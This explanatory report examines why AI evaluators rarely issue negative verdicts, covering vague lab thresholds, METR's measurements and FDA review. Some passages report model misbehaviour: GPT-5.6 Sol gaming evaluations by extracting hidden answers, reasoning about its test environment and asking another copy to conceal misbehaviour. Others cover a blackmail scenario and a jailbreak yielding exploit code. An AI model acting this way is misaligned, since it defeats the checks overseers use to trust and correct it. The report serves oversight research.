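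Evaluators sometimes publish results that aren't alarming. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, and UK AISI published the result. The institute depends on public money rather than donations, so it may be less tempted to alarm people, but governments also pay attention to frightening news.

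### Which pressure affects what

An evaluator can be too mild in its verdicts even when its findings are too harsh. Suppose it reports that a model tried to blackmail an engineer. The report can make the news, and a donor who worries about AI may think the money was well spent. The lab can reply that the scenario was artificial, or that it has fixed the fault, and release the model on schedule. The evaluator has run little risk of a false alarm because it never said the model was unfit for release.

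If an evaluator also says that the lab should not release the model, it gains a little more attention but takes on most of the risks described in this section. The recommendation threatens the lab's launch, and people will judge it by what happens next, when usually nothing will go wrong. According to Transformer, Apollo Research wrote in January 2024 that evaluations need to be especially trustworthy if a decision not to deploy would cost a company a lot of money and might end up in court, and that current evaluations could not withstand such scrutiny.

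The published record is consistent with this account, but it would also be consistent with evaluators being candid and models being reasonably safe. Nobody has measured how much money an alarming finding brings in, or shown that an evaluator withheld a negative verdict for fear of being wrong.

Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a justified warning. It was based on the kind of test the institute criticised two months later. If the model was merely following instructions, "scheming" was the wrong word for what it did. But a model that obeys harmful instructions too readily, as Anthropic thought the early snapshot did, may also be unfit for release. A control condition would have given a clearer picture of why the model behaved as it did, but Apollo's advice might have been the same.

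Exaggerated findings can also make a later negative verdict harder to believe. Mayne guesses that frightening demonstrations bring in more resources than they misdirect, but warns that overstating risks could damage the field's credibility with funders and the public. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggeration when it held back Mythos Preview, and an evaluator that advised against a release would have to persuade the same people.

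## Unclear thresholds and weak measurements

Even an evaluator with nothing to fear from a false alarm would need a clear standard to fail a model, and a measurement precise enough to show whether the model meets it. A court could not fine a driver for going "dramatically fast", or enforce a limit of 100 km/h if the car's speed could have been anywhere from 75 to 140. Evaluators of frontier models have sometimes had neither a clear standard nor a precise enough measurement.

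### What the thresholds leave undefined

Labs write most of their thresholds in words. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them. Anthropic doesn't define how much help is significant. If a model raised a student's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance would be ten times higher but still very small. Two careful evaluators could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

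The table adds wording from OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which METR applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, and from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Threshold | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | How much of an expert's work the model must be able to do |
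| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge | What is moderate, and how to measure subterfuge |
| OpenAI, Critical for AI self-improvement | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Which parts of a scientist's job the agent must do better than people |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration of AI research | AI progress "substantially accelerating" through the use of AI | How much is substantial |

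Labs can define their thresholds more precisely. Anthropic explains in footnotes that its threshold for new weapons refers to a team with millions of dollars, expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have, and weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19. It revised this threshold in May 2026, and two months later judged that Claude Opus 5 did not reach it. But it has not committed to a test or score that would determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

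Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are fair objections, since a test written for 2023 models would reveal little about 2026 models. Without a fixed test, though, outsiders can't know beforehand which result would lead the lab to declare the threshold reached. A drug company, by contrast, has to state before a trial begins which result will count as success.

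### What a lab does when it reaches a threshold

Defining thresholds more clearly would not necessarily lead to refusals, because crossing most thresholds triggers a requirement for safeguards. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. Similarly, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and released them in July 2026 with safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

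The release therefore depended on the word "sufficiently", which is vaguer than most thresholds. OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. An evaluator can judge from that figure how hard the company looked, but not how many weaknesses would have ruled out release, or how serious they would have had to be.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the one closest to the dangers METR studies. When Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, record all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and improve its own search for jailbreaks. None of these plans requires it to stop, though it can pause voluntarily at any time. It promises to delay development or deployment only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable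 model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

So an evaluator could prove that a model had crossed this threshold, and Anthropic could agree, thank the evaluator and carry on.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

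Anthropic added this threshold to its policy in October 2024, defining it as the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher or to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently AI uses it. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into two levels, so that a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job would trigger requirements before AI progress sped up dramatically.

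By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to rule out the lower level. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It replaced the junior researcher standard with one based on whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

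Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. In Anthropic's example, a lab normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Researchers working twice as fast would not achieve that, because they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that using AI to double overall progress would at first require speeding up researchers by a factor of four to nine, and by now perhaps ten, because the easiest improvements run out sooner.

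This is also why some of the most striking figures about Anthropic are weak evidence about whether the threshold has been met. In informal polls, its staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier, smaller claim, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

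Anthropic changed the threshold again on 8 July 2026 to exclude cases where AI was making research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors kept overall progress steady or slowing. It reasoned that the trend in these cases might simply continue rather than lead to runaway progress. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Under the current wording, Anthropic's models can reach the threshold in two ways. They may be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five of what people cost. Otherwise, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, and three further conditions apply:

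- The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research and not from extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would have to be likely to produce still faster acceleration.

No one can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so any judgment about whether progress has doubled depends on an estimate of that rate.

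#### From the August report to the November declaration

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and Brinsa both report that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Brinsa adds that this figure came from one leading indicator, and that Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

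A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so Anthropic's public statement was literally true. But in the policy's own example, that factor would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling, and no existing measurement could distinguish the two. METR's November conclusion reflects this difficulty: the July models were low-risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner reports, though, that METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

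By October the evidence for a doubling was stronger but still imprecise. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Brinsa, this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval runs from 25% below the threshold of two to 40% above it. It also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

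Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted would not have removed the doubt, because METR, which had seen it, wrote that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations". METR's estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

Over the next few days, well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 5 November METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed it. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had not contributed to its assessment or seen the redacted material, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November Anthropic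 said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

These answers don't strictly contradict each other. METR was judging models from July, Cotra was judging the company's recent pace, the system card covered a single model, and the filing was partly about models that did not exist yet. But a threshold that allows so many defensible answers is hard for an evaluator to enforce.

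There is good reason to declare the threshold met on the basis of expectations, because benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research that caused it has finished. Zinner notes that Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had missed such an acceleration until after it happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but listed them among the evidence it could not share.

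The declaration did not stop Anthropic's work. In a later essay, Amodei said that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) thinks, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, that this is far too little to prevent runaway self-improvement.

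### Two readings of the revisions

A sceptic would say that Anthropic raised its threshold as its models approached it. The company found it hard to rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher, and two weeks later it dropped that standard. In April it excluded one reading of the new standard that would have been easier to meet, and in July it excluded another, a week before the date its August report covered. Anthropic now suggests in its policy that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with milder requirements, a description that fits the standard it dropped.

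The more charitable reading is that the original threshold was poor and Anthropic corrected it. An AI's ability to replace a junior researcher is not dangerous in itself, and it may be a poor predictor of when AI progress will accelerate out of control. The two later changes dealt with real ambiguities, one of which outside readers had pointed out. Anthropic published every revision with an explanation. Karnofsky (2026) defended the February rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

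GovAI preferred that Anthropic be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it would not keep, but worried that other labs would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The November declaration is the best evidence for the charitable reading. Anthropic had not concluded that any current model had met the threshold, so it could have delayed the declaration if it had been determined to avoid the threshold. But by then the declaration had little effect on Anthropic, because the policy no longer required a pause to follow it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to disclose bad news early.

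Each revision looks reasonable by itself, and nothing in the record shows that Anthropic made any of them in bad faith. But all of the changes it explained in 2026 either made this threshold harder to reach or ruled out a reading that would have made it easier to reach. Anthropic's board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no outside evaluator has to agree. An evaluator may still be preparing a negative verdict under one version when the lab replaces that version.

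### Three measurements of one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what can go wrong with measurement. METR began with its usual time-horizon test, which estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) has stressed that these estimates are imprecise even in good conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

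With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had a further problem. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
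| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can reliably measure |

At 40 hours a week, the estimates run from less than two working days to nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of work.

The results differ so much because a few long tasks largely determine the estimate. Suppose a model attempts ten such tasks, solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and the tasks are beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 90%. If the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 75%, but it is based on only four tasks.

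None of these treatments is clearly right. When a model steals an answer, the result doesn't show whether it could have worked the answer out itself. Someone who wanted to misuse the model might also not care how it completed the task.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Together these suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models.

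That conclusion was probably correct. Critical is a very high threshold, and OpenAI judged that the model did not even reach High, the level below. A rough measurement is good enough when a model is far below the threshold.

However, METR could not show how far the model was from OpenAI's threshold. The threshold isn't expressed in hours, so nobody can say whether a true horizon of 270 hours would be close to it. Arguing from the trend is also least reliable when the trend changes, which is when a warning matters most. In November METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

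A negative verdict would have been hard to defend with the same evidence. If METR had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI could have replied that METR itself trusted none of its time-horizon estimates. METR could reach a favourable conclusion without the robust measurement that a negative verdict would have required.

### Showing what a model cannot do

Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but after a failure the evaluator has to work out whether the model lacked the ability or only the right instructions, tools or luck.

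An evaluator can miss a dangerous capability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who runs it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). The evaluator would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. An attacker who can try a thousand times is almost certain to succeed at least once. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator gives the model the same instructions and tools that an attacker would eventually find, and finding them may take much longer than the test.

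Short testing periods make these problems worse. METR had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who wants to misuse a released model has months. With so little time, an evaluator must choose between repeating a few tasks many times and trying a wider range, and has little time to check whether a low score came from a faulty test.

Better tests for more capable models also take longer to build. To know that a task takes 270 hours, an evaluator needs some idea of how long skilled people spend on it. If three people each completed 50 such tasks at $100 an hour, the total would be 40,500 hours and about $4 million. METR could probably raise the money, but the work would take many months, and new models now arrive every few weeks. The title of a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds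 that they are getting harder to measure.

If a model behaves differently whenever it thinks it is being tested, repeating the test won't make the results more reliable. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. It thought the company would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

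The reasoning has some merit, since a test that catches minor misbehaviour probably works. But if visible misbehaviour is partly reassuring and its absence may be alarming, it is hard to name a test result that would clearly justify failing the model. METR acknowledged that tests before deployment cannot settle whether a model is learning to evade monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to find out.

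### Who benefits from doubt

Vague thresholds and imprecise measurements lead to few negative verdicts because, at present, labs usually release a model when nobody reaches a conclusion about it. The vagueness doesn't favour release by itself. If nobody knows exactly what "significantly help" means, an evaluator could use the phrase to condemn a model as easily as to approve it.

A rule can instead put the burden of proof on the lab. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold before the company could forgo the stronger safeguards. If the evidence was unclear, it was supposed to treat the model as dangerous. Under the current policy, the AI research threshold counts as met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, which puts the burden on whoever thinks it has been met. The phrase "observe or expect" eases that burden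 by letting Anthropic act before it has proof, but only Anthropic can decide what it expects.

Labs still account for doubt through precautionary declarations, treating a threshold as reached because they cannot rule it out. Anthropic did this for known biological and chemical weapons with both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The practice benefits the public by putting safeguards in place without waiting for scientists to settle how much a model would help a terrorist.

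Declaring a threshold reached is also easier when it requires fewer new safeguards and less delay. Anthropic had already built the safeguards it applied to Opus 5.5, and the declaration did not delay the release. In February 2026, when Anthropic could not confidently rule out the lower AI research threshold for Opus 4.6, it wrote the extra report on sabotage but did not declare the threshold reached. Two cases can't establish that these burdens explain the difference, but they show that labs have not always declared a threshold reached when they couldn't rule it out.

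Precautionary declarations are an extreme case of the problem Cotra described in September 2026, that labs' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for outsiders to check. If a lab says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluator can hardly prove it wrong, and readers learn little about what the model can do. They also can't tell whether the next model is slightly or much more dangerous, because the lab will describe it as past the threshold either way.

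She proposes producing more evidence before trying to audit anything. Outside investigators would form specific hypotheses about how a lab might lose control of its models and look for ways to test them. This could take years and may still leave some questions open, so labs would need a rule for acting under uncertainty in the meantime.

But a precautionary declaration can also weaken a lab's reason to produce that evidence. If the lab may release a model with the same safeguards whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, an expensive study of the question will not change its decision. The lab would have much more reason to find out if it had to do so before releasing the model.

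## Who must prove what: evidence from drug regulation

Drug companies already work under a rule like that. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective, and it may not sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the evidence leaves too much doubt, the drug stays off the market. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, yet the agency often rejects their applications.

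### How the FDA reviews a drug

Drug companies, not the FDA, test new drugs. They normally start with small trials to check safety and find a dose, then run larger ones that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency doctors, explains that the agency studies full reports of these trials and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks.

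Before a main trial begins, the company names its primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, such as how many patients are alive after a year. This stops the company from picking a flattering outcome afterwards. By convention, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the company measured 20 unrelated outcomes and chose the best, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

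The FDA can refuse to review a plainly incomplete application. It did so for 73 (6.2%) of the 1,180 new drug applications covered by *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. Otherwise, its staff examine the data, often inspect the factory, and sometimes consult a committee of outside experts. They then either approve the drug or send a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its present form. The letter lists the problems and usually suggests how to fix them, and the company can then resubmit or give up.

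Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she kept asking for better data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. If she had done nothing, the company could have started selling the drug. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company had to wait for approval and also had to prove that its drug worked.

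### Why first applications fail

Sacks and colleagues at the FDA reported in 2014 on all 302 entirely new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them (151) at the first attempt. It later approved another 71, with a median delay of 435 days, and had not approved the remaining 80 when the study ended.

Many of the refusals were for gaps in the evidence. In 24 of the 151 failed first applications, the FDA was unsure whether the company had chosen the right dose. In 20, the company had chosen an endpoint that did not adequately reflect a benefit to patients. Just over half of the drugs that the FDA later approved had safety problems, and so did just over half of those it never approved. Weak evidence of effectiveness was much more common among the drugs it never approved (76%, against 39% of those later approved).

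A complete response letter often only delays approval, since 47% of the refused drugs were eventually approved. An FDA reviewer can send one without believing that the drug is harmful, and the company can recover from it.

Companies now win approval at the first attempt more often. According to preliminary FDA figures, 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in the 2024 fiscal year were approved at the first attempt. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 50%, because they also cover new versions of existing drugs. The regulatory affairs society RAPS reported an FDA official's figure of 85% for novel drugs approved in 2025, but that first-attempt rate counts only drugs that were eventually approved. Counted that way, the rate for 2000 to 2012 would have been 68% (151 of 222) instead of 50%.

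The FDA still routinely refuses drugs by any of these measures. In 2025 it sent 19 complete response letters refusing approval for 18 novel drugs. According to *US FDA Inconsistency?* in the trade publication Pink Sheet, it issued more refusals than approvals for new neuroscience drugs.

### Payment without a choice of judge

A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review an application that includes clinical trials, and industry fees fund about two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. If being paid by the companies they judge were enough to make evaluators almost never issue negative verdicts, the FDA would almost never issue one.

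A drug company rejected by the FDA can't apply to another American regulator, whereas the banker who fell out with Kolchinsky's unit at Moody's took his deal to another rating agency. The company also can't punish the FDA by withholding its next drug, unless it is willing to give up the American market, and it owes the fee whatever the FDA decides. Industry money therefore reaches the agency without giving any one company much power over it.

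But the burden of proof probably also contributes to the high number of refusals. Suppose reviewers examine 100 products, and the evidence shows that 30 are acceptably safe and 10 are not, but leaves 60 in doubt.

| Rule | Products released | Products held back |
|---|---|---|
| The maker must show that the product is safe | 30 | 70 |
| The reviewer must show that the product is unsafe | 90 | 10 |

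Both rows have the same reviewers, products and evidence, and the reviewers are equally candid, but one rule produces seven times as many refusals as the other. The numbers are invented, but any others that left some products in doubt would give an effect in the same direction. FDA review differs from AI evaluation in both the burden of proof and the applicant's lack of choice, so drug regulation can't show how much each contributes to the difference in refusals.

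Even a regulator with the same legal power can appear to refuse very few drugs. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new substances that Health Canada considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. The regulator approved 257 of them, or 94%, and issued a formal notice against only two submissions. Companies withdrew 14 others, 11 of them after the regulator had found data deficiencies that would have prevented approval. Someone who counted only formal refusals would miss most of the unfavourable judgements. Health Canada published few or no details about those deficiencies. An AI lab that shelves a model after a bad private assessment would leave even less of a public record, because it never had to submit an application.

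### Deadlines, and the charge of excessive caution

Industry fees may affect the FDA in a less direct way. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews so that it could hire more staff, and the FDA agreed in return to meet deadlines. It renegotiates these commitments with the industry every five years. It now aims to decide on most entirely new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for a priority drug.

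Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that the FDA's approvals clustered just before its review deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the result and pointed to errors in the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, treats this research as suggesting a link between deadlines and the quality of decisions. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so more of the risky drugs are still under review when the deadline approaches.

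AI evaluators work under much tighter deadlines than the FDA, and running out of time doesn't block a release. If METR's ten days with a model run out before it reaches a conclusion, the lab can release the model anyway, whereas a company still can't sell its drug if the FDA misses a deadline.

Other critics think the FDA refuses too often. When an approved drug kills people, the public can see who they were and who approved it, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards refusal. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, which argues strongly for faster approval, relies partly on a 1973 analysis by the economist Sam Peltzman. He concluded that the 1962 law had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably making them safer.

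For some patients the usual standard of proof does look too strict. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, that weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of withholding a good one. By that calculation, the best chance of approving a useless drug to accept is between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5%. The rate is higher because refusing a drug that works (a false alarm) harms a dying patient far more than approving one that doesn't (a miss).

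The law Peltzman studied is more than sixty years old, however, and the FDA has since become faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals with priority review has more than doubled since 1992. More than one in ten new drugs won approval based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, which stands in for a benefit that would take longer to measure. RAPS reported that half of the novel drugs approved in 2025 reached the United States before any other country. The critics have stronger evidence that officials lean towards caution, since the FDA is usually more cautious than its outside committees when it departs from their advice.

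FDA officials are this cautious because drugs need their approval. An official who approves a drug shares responsibility for what happens afterward, so doubt about a drug is a reason to reject it.

### What companies told the public about refusals

For most of its history, the FDA kept its refusal letters confidential, and the public learned about them mainly from the companies. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Lurie and colleagues, who had access to the letters through the FDA, compared 61 of them with the companies' announcements. For 11 letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 13, the press release gave none of the FDA's reasons. The companies disclosed 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%.

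Companies also left out some of the most serious findings. In seven letters, the FDA pointed to higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one company mentioned this. When the FDA refused to review an application, companies disclosed only 16% of the refusal letters and 5% of the reasons in them, according to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*.

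In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past rejection letters for drugs it had since approved. In September it began publishing letters for drugs it had not approved, and promised to release new ones soon after sending them. It still removes trade secrets. METR similarly gives Anthropic a right to redact, but the FDA makes the redactions itself rather than leaving them to the company.

Lurie's results are a reason for caution about AI system cards, in which the lab describes what outside testers found. The results don't prove that labs are as selective as drug companies, and Anthropic did publish Apollo's advice against deploying Claude Opus 4. But nobody can do a similar study of system cards without the evaluators' original reports.

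### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the United States, a lab can release a new model without anyone's approval, so if the government objects, it has to find a legal power to stop the release. The Commerce Department found one in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said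 that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without giving any details of the threat. The formal order came that evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order required Anthropic to get an export licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

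#### The legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown describes the government's two grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second was the Commerce Department's power to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

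Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

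None of these powers required the government to show that the models failed a safety standard. The government also did not publish its order or explain what Anthropic had to do to satisfy it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A drug company that receives a complete response letter knows much more about why its drug was not approved.

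#### Whether an evaluator was behind it

The only finding publicly connected to the order is Amazon's. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. That is an adverse finding about a safeguard, but Amazon was not a disinterested evaluator. It is a major investor in Anthropic, which would normally give it reason to keep quiet, and it also sells cloud services to governments and companies that worry about cyberattacks.

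Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, denied that Amazon's warning had decided the matter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own risk assessment, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such work. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, but said the law did not require them to. The centre may have given officials a negative verdict in private, but it has not published one.

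Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that US officials, UK AISI and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's later tests of other models, three weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted to ordinary defensive work.

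A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. Anthropic then fixed the problem by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic reported that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

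On 26 June the government let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If Anthropic's tests are right, the order was a false alarm about this jailbreak. Even so, it got a safeguard changed within 18 days, which no outside evaluator could have compelled. Neither the order nor its removal settled whether Mythos 5 was safe in other ways. Weeks later, UK AISI saw Mythos 5 act against real targets on the internet.

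### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that asked agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which labs could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the executive order as an attempt to oversee cyber risks without giving up the administration's opposition to regulation.

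The June withdrawal made it risky for a lab to decline. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this path. An administration official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

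Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. As the title indicates, the think tank doesn't consider the arrangement truly voluntary. For the most capable models, the burden of proof may have begun to move towards the lab, though outsiders can't read the standard it has to meet. If officials object to a model and the lab quietly delays it or limits who can use it, the public will see no refusal, much as with the drugs that companies withdrew in Canada.

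### What the law requires of outside evaluation

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Each must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, even if none were.

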